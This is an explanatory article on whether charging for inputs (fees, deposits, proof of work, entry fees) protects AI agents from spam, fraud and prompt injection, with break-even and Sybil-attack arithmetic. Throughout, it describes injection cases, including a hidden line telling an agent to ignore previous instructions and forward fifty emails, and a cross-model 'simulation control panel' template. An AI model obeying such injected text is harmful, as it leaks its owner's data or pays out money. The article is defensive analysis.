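# Does charging for inputs protect AI agents from adversarial messages and prompt injection?

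## What it means to charge for an AI agent's inputs

An AI agent is a language model that reads inputs and acts on them through tools such as email, a browser or a wallet. Anyone who knows an agent's address can write to it, and some senders will want to sell it things, lie to it or take control of it. One proposed defence is to charge for inputs, which means the sender has to pay money, put up a deposit or have a computer work through a calculation before the agent reads the message. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring a calculation for each email in the early 1990s, and economists and software companies later worked on several kinds of electronic postage. Interest in the idea has revived with AI agents, partly because an agent with a wallet can pay another agent without a person typing in a card number.

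### One inbox and three strangers

Suppose a small firm lets an AI agent manage its inbox and pay invoices. Three strangers email the firm on the same morning.

The anti-spam organisation Spamhaus defines spam as unsolicited bulk email, such as an offer for office chairs that an advertiser sends to a million addresses. Kgomo points out in *When the Senders Are Machines* that this definition depends on consent and bulk, so a relevant, courteous message can still be spam. AI agents now send such messages. In September 2026, Kgomo received a pitch from an agent called Christopher, which named the competitors of Kgomo's publishing tool and offered to write a memo about them. The recipient of one tailored message like this can't tell from it how many others were sent.

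A scammer posing as the firm's regular printing company writes that the company has changed banks and that last month's bill is still unpaid. Both claims are false, but the message contains no trick aimed at software, and a human bookkeeper could fall for it too.

Prompt injection is text written so that a model treats it as an instruction when it should treat it as content. For example, an attacker sends what looks like an ordinary invoice, with an extra line in white letters on a white background. Nylas, whose software connects programs to mailboxes, gives a typical version of such a line in its documentation, an order to ignore all previous instructions and forward the last 50 messages to an outside address.

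The attacker could also leave the email clean and put the hidden line on a web page that the agent will open while it checks the invoice. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reproduces such lines from live pages, including one that tells any language model reading it to email out its prompt data together with a limerick about cheese. The choice of route matters for a defence based on payment because only the email passes through the inbox. Below, a direct injection is one in a message that the attacker sends to the agent, and an indirect injection is one in material that the agent fetches itself.

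Security writers usually distinguish direct from indirect injection by who it comes from. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts an injection as direct when it comes from the system's own user and as indirect when it comes from a third party. By that definition, an injection in a stranger's email is indirect whether or not anyone paid to send it.

### Why a model mixes up instructions and content

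*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop an agent usually runs. The developer's standing instructions and the owner's request go first into a text called the context. The model then writes a tool call, such as a request for the newest unread email. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the model reads all of it before writing the next call. When the agent has to decide about an invoice, the owner's request and the stranger's email are parts of one document, separated only by a label. The label is also text, so an attacker can imitate it.

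Older software had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which programmers have mostly fixed. An attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by passing the command and the user's entry to the database separately, so that the database never runs the entry as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that the same fix doesn't work for language models because they have no separate place for commands. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to prioritize its owner's orders, mark untrusted passages, or run a detector over incoming text. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that they can ever eliminate the weakness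 as the database fix did.

Even a clean separation would not stop the scammer's email. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The statement about approval is a claim, and the agent needs to know whether it is true. A defence that blocks every outside claim would also make the agent ignore real approvals, which are most of what an office assistant handles.

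Real attacks often combine the two. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) includes an email that reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting, asks for an employee's name and address, and adds that the assistant tool has "full authorization" to process them. The email is partly an order and partly a lie about who gave the order. OpenAI concludes that spotting such a message is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context needed. The scammer and the attacker are therefore better thought of as two ends of a range, though they differ enough to merit separate names.

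### The forms a charge can take

A paid inbox accepts a message, or moves it up the queue, only if a payment comes with it. For example, AIBTC's *Inbox Skill* (2026), an add-on that agents use to write to one another, charges 100 satoshis per message, which is a millionth of a bitcoin, or ten cents when a bitcoin costs $100,000. Ordinary code can check the payment before the message reaches the model. The wording of a message can't get around that check, which is an advantage over defences that rely on the model's own reading.

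The simplest charge is a fee, which the sender pays for each message and does not get back. The fee may go to the recipient, to the company that runs the channel or, in some proposals, to a public authority. MCI Mail, a commercial email network that opened in 1983, charged 50 cents for the first 500 characters of each message and kept the money (Guay, 2026, *Email has never been free*).

*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) models what a recipient can learn from a sender's willingness to pay a fee. Let *s* be what a message is worth to its sender if somebody reads it, *r* what it is worth to the recipient, and *c* the sender's cost of sending it. Without a fee, the sender sends every message for which *s* > *c*. With a fee *t*, the sender sends only those for which *s* > *c* + *t*. The recipient can therefore infer from a paid message that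 the sender hoped to gain more than *c* + *t*, but the payment by itself gives no information about *r*. A customer with a large order would pay the fee, and so would a scammer hoping to take the firm's money.

Proof of work replaces the money with evidence that the sender's computer has done a set amount of calculation. Hashcash, the best-known version for email, requires the sender to solve a puzzle that takes a while to solve and almost no time to check. This uses the sender's electricity and time, but nobody collects a payment, so the recipient isn't compensated for reading. The recipient learns that some computer did the work, but not whose. Loder and colleagues note that spammers can use hijacked machines, in which case the burden falls on the machines' owners. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, adapt the idea to language models by having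 a website require a visiting agent to solve reasoning puzzles before it can enter. The agent's operator pays the model's supplier for the tokens, and the website receives none of that money.

With a refundable deposit, the sender puts up money and loses it if the recipient judges the message unwanted or ignores it. In the version that Loder and colleagues call an attention bond, the recipient announces the amount in advance, reads the message, and is then free to keep the money or return it. If the deposit is φ and the recipient keeps it with probability *p*, the sender's expected cost is *p*φ. A one-dollar deposit therefore costs an advertiser 90 cents on average if recipients keep it nine times in ten, and costs an old friend next to nothing. Unlike a fee, the deposit separates these two senders, because each knows what they have written and has to consider how the recipient will take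 it. When a sender posts a deposit, the recipient can infer that the sender expects either a good reception or a gain large enough to cover the loss.

*The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different rule. The deposit gets the sender an earlier place in the reading queue but doesn't guarantee a favourable reply. The sender gets it back if the agent reads and answers the message, and otherwise forfeits it. Both rules settle the deposit after the message is read, which is a problem when the message deceives its reader. A firm that believes the story about the printer's new bank has no reason to keep the scammer's deposit. Under the rule of Sreedhar and colleagues, an agent that pays the false bill and writes back to confirm has answered the message, so the scammer also gets the deposit back.

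The last form is an entry fee, which a sender pays once per identity and which then covers any number of messages. The platform operator normally keeps it. MCI Mail had something close to this too, a $35 annual charge for a mailbox on top of the price per message. The reasoning behind entry fees comes from research on reputation. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) note that people who behave badly on the internet can easily return under a new name. Communities can respond by making newcomers "pay their dues", treating them poorly until they have earned a good name. An entry fee replaces this poor treatment with a cash payment. The recipient learns that the sender paid for the identity and would have to pay again after a ban, but learns nothing about the particular message. The fee also puts a price on the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many separate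 participants.

Any of these charges can apply to strangers only. A recipient can keep a list of known correspondents who can write for free, and charge only for first contact. Loder and colleagues locate the problem at first contact, when the sender does not yet know the recipient's tastes and the recipient does not yet know the sender.

### What a charge might protect

The firm with the invoice agent has at least four things to lose, and a charge need not protect them equally.

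One is the cost of reading. Sreedhar and colleagues stress that delivering a message to an agent costs little, while the agent's capacity to read is limited. Every message uses tokens that somebody pays for and takes up room in the agent's limited context. Even a short message can be expensive to process. NIST describes short injected prompts that make a model work on a long, pointless task before it answers.

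Honest senders need the agent to read their messages. If the agent reads twenty messages an hour and a thousand arrive, a real customer's order may expire unread even if no one is trying to deceive the agent. A charge can help that customer by reducing the number of messages in the queue, but it can also make the customer give up if they have little money or no wallet.

The agent's judgement is a separate issue. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds and hears from a customer that an earlier refund never arrived. The employee follows the rules and wants to serve the company, but may still get the facts wrong by believing a false story.

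Obedience fails when the agent carries out a stranger's task instead of its owner's. The white line in the invoice is meant to cause this failure. The damage depends on what the agent can do and how much discretion its instructions leave. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises against telling an agent to review one's email and "take whatever action is needed", because such a broad instruction makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the model.

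Reading costs and crowding grow with the number of messages, so a charge that halves the traffic should reduce both by roughly half. But a single message can seriously harm the firm if it contains a false invoice or hijacks the agent, so the volume of traffic is a poor measure of the danger from these attacks.

### Two expectations

Many people who have run a mailbox believe that abuse exists because messages are free, and that charging for them would end it. In *I built a pay-to-email service*, Ultra Dune calculates that at one cent per email, a million messages would cost $10,000, making spam "economically impossible". Ultra Dune is selling the service, but the reasoning is sound for bulk attackers, who send very many messages and expect a tiny gain from each.

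Charging for inputs may also make prompt injections more expensive to develop. David C thinks an attacker will probably have to refine an injection before it works, and would pay for each failed attempt. Payments also tend to leave a record. Guay observes that MCI Mail's customers had to write from an account the company could bill, which was at least enough to make a would-be spammer hesitate.

One could instead expect a price to stop only senders with little to gain. Guay gives an example from before MCI Mail existed. In 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the computer maker DEC, sent what is usually called the first spam email to about 400 people over ARPANET, the government-funded forerunner of the internet. It brought in an estimated $13 million in sales. At MCI Mail's later prices, the mailing would have cost about $200, or 50 cents for every $32,500 of sales.

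A targeted attacker sends few messages and expects a large gain from each. If the firm's agent can pay out $5,000, and a given message has a one in a hundred chance of making it do so, that message is worth $50 to the attacker. Leaving aside other costs, $50 is the break-even fee, at which the expected profit from one more message is zero. Very few honest customers would pay $50 to ask about a delivery. Loder and colleagues criticize flat charges in general because they can block messages that are worth sending and let harmful ones through.

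The two camps disagree mainly about who is writing to the agent, how much one success is worth to them, and how many attempts they need, and less about economics. These are questions of fact, and the evidence comes from several kinds of research. Economists have modelled senders who weigh a price against a gain. Other researchers have calculated how postage would affect real email traffic, or measured what spammers and fraudsters earn. Sreedhar and colleagues simulated societies of up to 16,000 agents that arrange meetings and look for partners. Security researchers measure the success rate per attempt, the share of single injection attempts that make an agent do what the attacker wants, but they rarely charge the attacker for each attempt. The email studies do cover prices, but they concern human readers, who can't be hijacked by instructions hidden in white text. In the Freysa game, players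 paid real money for each message they sent to an agent, trying to persuade it to release a prize.

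## When an attack is worth its fee in theory

The $50 break-even fee for the firm's invoice agent is the attacker's gain multiplied by the chance of success. This calculation leaves out the attacker's other costs and the honest senders, who have to pay the same fee.

### The break-even fee

Let *p* be the success rate per attempt, *V* the attacker's gain from one success, *c* the cost of writing and sending one message, and *f* the fee. One more message brings in *pV* on average and costs *f* + *c*, so an attacker who wants a profit keeps sending as long as

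*pV* > *f* + *c*

The break-even fee is therefore *pV* − *c*. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, applies the same test to online crime in general. The average gain across all attacks, including failed ones, must exceed the average cost, which includes finding victims and turning stolen access into money.

With automated tools, *c* is tiny. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) puts the final step of writing one tailored injection at about $0.0001. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) report 0.6 seconds of GPU time per attempt, or $0.0005 at $3 per GPU-hour. Even a one-cent fee is 20 to 100 times these costs, so most of the examples below ignore *c*.

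Many attacks also need preparation, such as developing a text that works. If this costs *D* once, an attacker who sends *n* messages earns *n*(*pV* − *f* − *c*) − *D*. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy model of the same form, where an attack's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the development cost. That cost can be low, since training the automated injection attacker in *Agent Against Agent* (2026) cost about $20 out of pocket, not counting the use of a coding-assistant subscription.

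The attacker has already spent *D* before deciding whether to send another message, so *D* doesn't change the break-even fee, but it does affect whether anyone starts. If *D* is $20, an attacker who expects to make $49 per message recovers it with the first message, while one who expects to make a thousandth of a cent has to send two million, or four million if a fee takes half the margin.

All this assumes that the sender pays the fee for every message. If an inbox charges once per conversation, an attacker who makes ten attempts in one conversation pays only a tenth of the fee for each. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) discusses a related weakness in website checks that make a visitor prove it is an AI agent. A client can pay for a model to pass the check and then do everything else with a cheap script, which spreads the cost of the model over all the later operations.

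### Paying for repeated attempts

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* and costs a fee *f*, the attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average and pays an average of *f*/*p* in fees to get the first success. With a $1 fee and a 1% success rate, the average total is $100. The chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that this chance is about 60% after 90 attempts at the same success rate. About 5% of attackers would still have no success after 300 attempts.

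An attacker who plans to keep sending messages until one works expects to make *V* − (*f* + *c*)/*p*, which is positive exactly when *pV* exceeds *f* + *c*. Past failures are no reason to stop, since the next message has the same odds of working as the first.

Real attempts depart from this in at least two ways, with opposite effects. First, some targets are much harder than others, and the attacker doesn't know in advance how hard a given target is. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a harmful answer out of a model. They let the success rate vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. Common attacks often fit an α below 1, which means that a sizeable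 group of requests almost never succeeds. These requests make the average number of attempts to a first success infinite, so dividing *f* by the average *p* gives an answer that is much too low.

A fee also affects when a sensible attacker gives up on a target, which the simple formula ignores. After *n* failures, the expected success rate of the next attempt is α/(α + β + *n*), so it falls with every failure. Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in one of their simulations, which gives a first attempt about a 9% chance. Suppose that success is worth $1,000 and that agents' vulnerability varies as it does in that simulation. With a $1 fee, the attacker should quit after 396 failures, by which point the attack would have succeeded against about 85% of targets. With a $10 fee, the attacker should quit after 36 failures, and the attack would have succeeded against about 61%. Both fees are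 far below the initial break-even fee of $91, but raising the fee from $1 to $10 increases the share of unharmed targets from 15% to 39%.

The other departure is that attackers learn. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models, then reran a selection of the successful injections. Those that had beaten the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to break, worked again on the same model at least half the time. An attacker may therefore pay high fees for the first success but only about 2*f* for each one after that. The fees spent finding the injection become part of *D*, and the attacker can spread them over many victims.

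An attacker can also do much of the discovery outside the paid inbox, by renting access to the same model, building an imitation of the firm's agent and practising on it. The imitation doesn't need to be exact. The injections that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. David C is probably right that an attacker would have to refine an injection, but a fee makes this expensive only if the refining happens in the paid inbox. The firm's best protection against this practice is whatever the attacker can't copy, such as the firm's private instructions and filters.

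### What honest senders will pay

Let *w* be the most that an honest sender will pay to have a message read. A fee keeps that sender only if it is below *w*, and it deters the attacker only if it is at least *pV* − *c*. A fee that does both exists only if

*pV* < *w* + *c*

In Loder and colleagues' notation, *w* + *c* is *s*, what an honest message is worth to its sender. So the condition is that the attacker expects to gain less from a message than an honest sender does.

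A hypothetical bulk attacker who gains $10 from one message in a million breaks even at a fee of $0.00001 per message. If customers will pay up to a dollar, the firm can charge anything between those two amounts. The upper limit is 100,000 times the lower one, so it hardly matters if the firm's estimates are off by a factor of ten. Even without a fee, this attacker can't afford to have a language model write each message afresh, since $0.0001 for the writing is ten times the expected gain.

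A targeted attacker who gains $50,000 from one message in a thousand breaks even at a fee of $50 per message. At a fee of $1, the attacker spends $1,000 on average to make $50,000. The firm cannot raise the fee enough to deter this attacker without losing the customers who refuse to pay more than a dollar. Only an unusual sender, such as someone offering to settle a lawsuit, would pay $50 to reach the firm.

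Honest senders differ in how much they will pay, so *w* is a demand curve, and each fee increase deters a few more of them. An investor with a crowded inbox may have many correspondents who would pay $50. But people whom honest senders will pay a lot to reach often have a lot to steal, so *V* often rises with *w*.

Theoretical work on blockchains supports the part of this argument about bulk attacks. Blockchain users pay for each transaction, but on some fast networks trading bots still send floods of speculative transactions, hoping that a few will be profitable. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (2026) models this traffic and finds that a high enough minimum fee caps the volume of spam and preserves room for ordinary users. The fee works without anyone having to identify which transactions are spam.

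### Bulk and targeted attackers

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) uses the same kind of arithmetic to explain why most internet users escape serious harm even though they ignore most security advice. It separates attacks by how their costs grow with the number of victims. A scalable attack, such as a generic phishing email, costs little more to send to two million people than to one million. A targeted attack takes work for each victim, so attacking twice as many people costs twice as much.

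Revenue in either case is the number of people reached, times the share who fall for it, times the average value of a victim. Herley's example starts from a documented spam campaign that earned $2,800 from 350 million emails. An attacker who spends the same $2,800 on minimum-wage labour, at an hour per person, reaches 386 people. To earn as much as the spammer, this attacker needs the success rate times the value per victim to be about 900,000 times higher. In an experiment that Herley cites, personalising phishing emails raised the share of recipients fooled from 16% to 72%, a factor of only 4.5. The remaining factor of about 200,000 has to come from choosing richer victims, so the targeted attacker can match the spammer only if a few people have most of the value and outsiders can tell who they are.

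A bulk attack can work on its victim and still lose money, because the attacker also pays for the failed attempts. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) considers people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose that 1% of users do this, and that a program can find the dog's name for 1% of users and the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into one account per million people tried. If a hundred criminals have the same idea, they all get into the same account and share what is in it. The paper concludes that diversity matters more than strength, so users can all be careless if they are careless in different ways.

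Herley observes that any cost that grows in proportion to the number of victims stops an attack from being scalable, and gives a small charge per email as an example. A spammer who pays per email has to choose recipients, as a targeted attacker does, which is hard when good victims are rare. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the attacker has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among worthwhile victims than among everyone else.

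To break even, an attacker needs a success rate of (*f* + *c*)/*V*, where *f* is the fee, *c* is the attacker's other costs per message, and *V* is the value of a successful attack. If a success is worth $5,000 and other costs are negligible, the attacker needs one success in 5,000 messages at a $1 fee and one in 500 at a $10 fee. At the higher fee, the attacker therefore has to know enough about victims to succeed ten times as often.

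### Agents are more alike than people

Herley wrote about human victims and, for targeted attacks, human labour. Both assumptions look weaker for AI agents.

Many agents run on a small number of models, so one attack may work against many of them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that when all the agents in a system share a base model, a single adversarial prompt can make them all fail at once. Dziemian and colleagues found a similar weakness across different models. One template, which tells the agent that it is inside a simulation with a special control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and against 9 of the 13 models. Agents still differ in what they are allowed to do and how much money they hold, so the value of a successful attack, *V*, varies between agents even where the probability of success, *p*, does not.

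A fee deters attacks less when many agents read the same source. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) examines false stories planted in a news feed that automated trading agents read. One story reaches every agent on the feed, so an additional victim costs the attacker nothing. The estimated profit from trading ahead of the agents is only about $10 per agent, but with 10,000 agents the story would be worth about $100,000. If the feed charged for posting, the attacker would pay once to reach all *N* readers, so the break-even fee would be *N* times *pV*. A paid inbox is a stronger deterrent because the attacker has to pay for each copy.

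Herley's argument also relies on each victim taking an hour of work, which automation removes. Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers used to choose between attacking many people and tailoring attacks to a few, and that language models let them do both. In one test, a model searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron and found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional scanning tool, with fewer mistakes. It cost $60 to $100, against $1.50 for the tool. In May 2025 they judged that such attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but they expected this to change because the price of a given level of model performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years.

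The costs measured in 2026 suggest that personalised attacks are worthwhile against valuable targets. Herley calculated that personalising ordinary spam pays only if it adds less than $0.00002 to the cost of a message. At $0.0001, a model is still five times too expensive for spam, but that cost is negligible when the target is an agent that can pay out thousands of dollars.

The best theoretical argument for a fee is probably that it could restore a cost that automation has removed. Herley's targeted attacker spent an hour of minimum-wage work, or about $7.25, on each victim, and that cost kept most people safe. A fee of $7.25 per message would put an automated attacker roughly where the human one was in 2010, able to make money only from victims of well above average value. The drawback is that customers would also have to pay the fee, whereas only attackers bore the old cost.

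Cashing out may be easier as well. Herley notes that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves depend on "money mules", people who accept a reversible transfer and forward the money in an irreversible form. A shortage of mules limits how much thieves can steal. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can make the irreversible payment itself. *V* is then close to the full amount taken, whereas a stolen bank password may sell for a fraction of a penny per dollar in the account.

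None of these calculations covers an attacker who isn't after money. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame from their model, along with those who want one particular victim. *StarveSpam* (2025) cites a 2015 Bitcoin "stress test" whose organizers showed that an adversary may spend hundreds of bitcoins just to degrade the service. If a competitor wants the firm's agent to stop working, *V* is what the disruption is worth to that competitor, which the firm has no good way to estimate.

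### How a fee changes the mix of messages

Suppose the firm's inbox receives 1,000 honest messages, 10,000 bulk messages and 5 targeted attacks in a month, and the firm then introduces a $1 fee. All the bulk senders leave. So do 800 of the honest senders, who have small questions or no wallet. The targeted attackers stay because they expect $50 per message.

| | Before the fee | After the fee |
|---|---|---|
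| Honest messages | 1,000 | 200 |
| Bulk messages | 10,000 | 0 |
| Targeted attacks | 5 | 5 |
| Targeted share | 0.05% | 2.4% |

A randomly chosen message is now about 54 times more likely to be a targeted attack, but the agent reads the whole inbox, which contains as many attacks as before. If nothing else changes, the expected loss is still $250 a month, from five messages that each have a one in a thousand chance of costing $50,000.

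The smaller inbox does let the firm spend more on reading each message. If it used to spend a tenth of a cent per message, the same $11 now allows about five cents, enough for a better model or a second check. The fees bring in another $205.

A fee also improves detection. Suppose a filter catches 90% of targeted attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Before the fee, it flags about 110 harmless messages along with 4 or 5 attacks, and a person reviewing them will soon stop looking carefully. After the fee, it flags 2 harmless messages and the same 4 or 5 attacks. Herley's point about rare victims works in the defender's favour here, because a mediocre test becomes useful once what it is meant to detect is less rare.

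Whether the fee is worthwhile depends mostly on the value of the 800 lost messages. If the extra scrutiny halves *p*, the firm saves $125 a month, and its total gain including the fees is $330, or about 41 cents per lost message. If the average lost message was worth more than that to the firm, the fee did more harm than good. A shop would probably be worse off with the fee, while someone whose unsolicited mail is mostly requests for favours might not be.

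The fee can also make attacks more successful. Suppose the agent could read only 1,100 messages a month, picked at random. Before the fee, it would have opened about a tenth of the inbox, including 100 honest messages and an average of 0.5 targeted attacks. With the fee, it opens everything, so it reads twice as many honest messages but ten times as many attacks, because the firm loses the little protection that crowding provided. Attacks also become more successful if the agent or its owner starts to treat payment as a sign of good faith and checks paid messages less carefully. The firm benefits from a smaller inbox only if it uses the spare capacity to scrutinize messages.

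### Raising the fee or lowering the stakes

The attacker's profit per message is *pV* − *f* − *c*, so the firm can reduce it by raising *f*, lowering *p* or lowering *V*. If the attacker sends the message anyway, the firm's expected loss is *p* times the damage, so lowering *p* reduces this loss but raising *f* does not. The table below uses the $50,000 attack with a one in a thousand chance of success, ignores *c*, and assumes that the firm loses what the attacker gains.

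| The firm's choice | Attacker's expected profit per message | Firm's expected loss per message sent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 fee | $49 | $50 |
| $10 fee | $40 | $50 |
| $1 fee, *p* cut to 1 in 10,000 | $4 | $5 |
| $1 fee, total loss capped at $1,000 | $0 | $1 |
| $1 fee, both changes | −$0.90 | $0.10 |

Raising the fee tenfold hardly affects this attacker and drives away more customers. Cutting *p* tenfold reduces the loss tenfold even if it deters no one, and it does so without charging strangers more. Together, both changes lower the break-even fee to ten cents, so a $1 fee, which was useless against the original attack, now makes it unprofitable.

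Lowering *p* reduces the fee needed to deter an attacker, but the defences that do this can also make the agent less useful. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a system of six cooperating agents, in which four changes to the architecture cut injection success from 31.2% to 4.2%. For an attacker with $1,000 to gain, the break-even fee falls from $312 to $42, which is still more than most customers would pay. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), a stronger defence, IPIGuard, holds the success rate below 1%, but it uses 14,605 tokens and about 14 seconds per task. It also keeps only 67.7% utility on harmless tasks, so the agent handles honest senders' requests less well.

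Limits on *V* are usually simpler, because ordinary software can enforce them without understanding the message. The firm can cap the agent's spending, give it access to only one account, or require a person to approve any payment to a new recipient. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that narrow permissions limit the damage from a compromised agent but do not prevent injected instructions from steering it. Human approval can also lower *p*, since the attacker has to fool a person as well as the agent, although a convincing story about the printer's new bank may fool both.

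A cap on the agent's payments has to apply to the total. If the agent can pay at most $1,000 at a time but can do so fifty times, a hijacker can still take $50,000. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a payment protocol that caps total losses in open markets of AI agents. Each agent limits how much it can lose to each agent it trusts, and honest participants together can lose at most the sum of the limits on links between the honest and dishonest parts of the network. Creating more fake sellers doesn't raise that sum.

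Fraud checks after the agent has acted work in a similar way. Florêncio and Herley's model multiplies the attacker's entire revenue by the chance that the bank fails to stop the transfer. A bank that stops nine fraudulent payments in ten therefore cuts the break-even fee to a tenth for every kind of attack, including those not yet invented. They suggest that a bank may gain more from improving these checks than from new technology that helps customers avoid being compromised.

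Spending caps and fraud checks work best when the attacker wants money. If the white line in the invoice makes the agent forward the last 50 emails to an outside address, no spending cap applies and nobody can take the emails back. The firm may also lose much more than the attacker gains, for example if the emails contain a customer's medical details that sell for a few dollars. A fee just above what the attacker expects to earn would stop that attack, but to set it the firm would have to guess how much its confidential information is worth to the attacker.

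## What it costs to pose as many senders

A firm that doesn't want to charge for every message can limit each sender instead. It might read ten free messages from any new address, block an address that sends something harmful, or accept one message an hour from each. All three rules apply to addresses, because the firm can't see who is behind them. If a new address costs *C* and comes with *q* free messages, someone who keeps changing addresses pays *C*/*q* per message. If an address costs 26 cents, a quota of ten messages amounts to a fee of 2.6 cents per message. Being blocked costs the sender 26 cents, and an attacker who wants to send 1,000 messages within the hour needs 1,000 addresses. If addresses are free, these rules restrict only people who keep the same one.

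### Why one party can pass for many

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that the problem of one sender posing as many has no general technical solution. A computer that receives messages over a network sees only identities, not the entities, such as people or other computers, that present them. To find out whether two identities belong to different entities, it can ask a trusted authority, run a test itself, or rely on identities it has already accepted.

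A test of whether identities belong to separate senders has to require something one entity can't do twice at once, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit. But the weakest honest participant also has to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can present ρ identities. For example, a server as powerful as 1,000 cheap phones can pass for 1,000 phones. The tests also have to run simultaneously. Otherwise the attacker can use the same machine to solve the puzzle for one identity after another, without limit.

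Vouching doesn't help much. If a newcomer needs ten vouchers, an attacker who gets ten identities through the tests can have them vouch for any number of others. If honest participants run their tests at different times, even an attacker with the weakest machine can present a different name to each group of ten. With 1,000 honest participants, the attacker gets 100 identities accepted.

Douceur concludes that equal resources and simultaneous tests are unrealistic in large systems, which leaves a trusted authority as the remaining defence. Some systems depend on one implicitly. A network that recognises computers by their internet addresses relies on the organisations that allocate those addresses, and a change in how they allocate them can break the network's security. Platforms that text a code to each new user rely on mobile carriers in the same way.

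Unlike computing power, money spent on one identity can't be reused for another, so the payments don't need to be simultaneous. The inequality between attackers and honest senders remains, though, and is probably worse, because an attacker's budget can exceed an honest sender's by more than its computing power does.

### Dues, entry fees and the wealthy cheat

Friedman and Resnick calculated how much a community loses when its members can get new names cheaply. In their model, strangers meet in random pairs and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players.

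The threat of punishment is enough to sustain cooperation if names are permanent, but if names are free, cheats can escape punishment by taking new ones, so newcomers have to accept poor treatment. The community could instead trust everyone until somebody cheats and then stop all cooperation, but one typing error or one malicious player would ruin that arrangement. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better than treating newcomers poorly.

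The loss is α/(2 − α) of the value of full cooperation. When a tenth of the players leave each round, this is about 5%, and it approaches 18% as α nears 0.3, the limit of their proof. An inbox for strangers probably lies beyond that limit, because many honest senders write only once. They would pay the dues and never get a veteran's benefits.

An entry fee lets the community trust newcomers immediately, but it excludes some of them. Friedman and Resnick consider a case in which a given sum matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones. A fee high enough to stop the wealthy from cheating and rejoining keeps the poor out. More generally, the best fee often excludes some honest players and still fails to deter the wealthiest cheats. Sharing the proceeds among members doesn't solve this, because people who expect to leave soon won't recover what they paid.

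Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks who a person is and signs a single pseudonym for each community, using a cryptographic method that prevents the intermediary from learning which pseudonym it signed. A ban then works equally well against rich and poor. However, the intermediary is a central authority of the kind Douceur thought necessary, and it has to distinguish real people from invented ones. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Web fraud enters a new age*, reports that dark-web markets sell complete synthetic identities that can pass banks' checks on new customers, from $200 each.

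### The critical ratio

Even if nobody can prevent a Sybil attack, it may cost more than it brings in. In *Quantifying Resistance to the Sybil Attack* (2008), Margolin and Levine show that the attack is worthwhile only if *V*/*C* exceeds a critical value, where *V* is the value of the attacker's goal and *C* is the cost of one identity. The critical value is specific to each application and goal, and depends on how many identities the attack takes and how much each one adds to its chance of success.

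In a vote with 1,000 honest participants, an attacker who needs a majority has to buy 1,001 identities, so the critical value is 1,001. At a dollar per identity, the attack pays only if winning is worth more than $1,001.

Their detailed example is onion routing, which hides who is talking to whom by passing traffic through a chain of volunteer computers. In a simplified version, an attacker can link a sender to a recipient by controlling both the first and the last computer in the chain. With *N* honest computers and *s* fake ones, the chance of this is about (*s*/(*N* + *s*))². The attack makes a profit if

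*V*(*s*/(*N* + *s*))² > *sC*

which is the same as *V*/*C* > (*N* + *s*)²/*s*. The right-hand side is smallest when *s* = *N*, where it equals 4*N*. With 1,000 honest computers, linking one conversation has to be worth at least 4,000 times the cost of an identity. The network becomes harder to attack as it grows, even though the price of joining stays the same.

Margolin and Levine propose a recurring fee for each identity. Its advantage over a single fee is clearest when an attacker can reuse identities. If a community votes every month and a typical honest member stays for a year, a single fee of $12 and a monthly fee of $1 cost that member the same. An attacker who needs 1,001 identities to control the vote for five years pays $12,012 with the single fee and $60,060 with the monthly one. The attacker also can't stockpile identities cheaply, because each one incurs fees until it is used.

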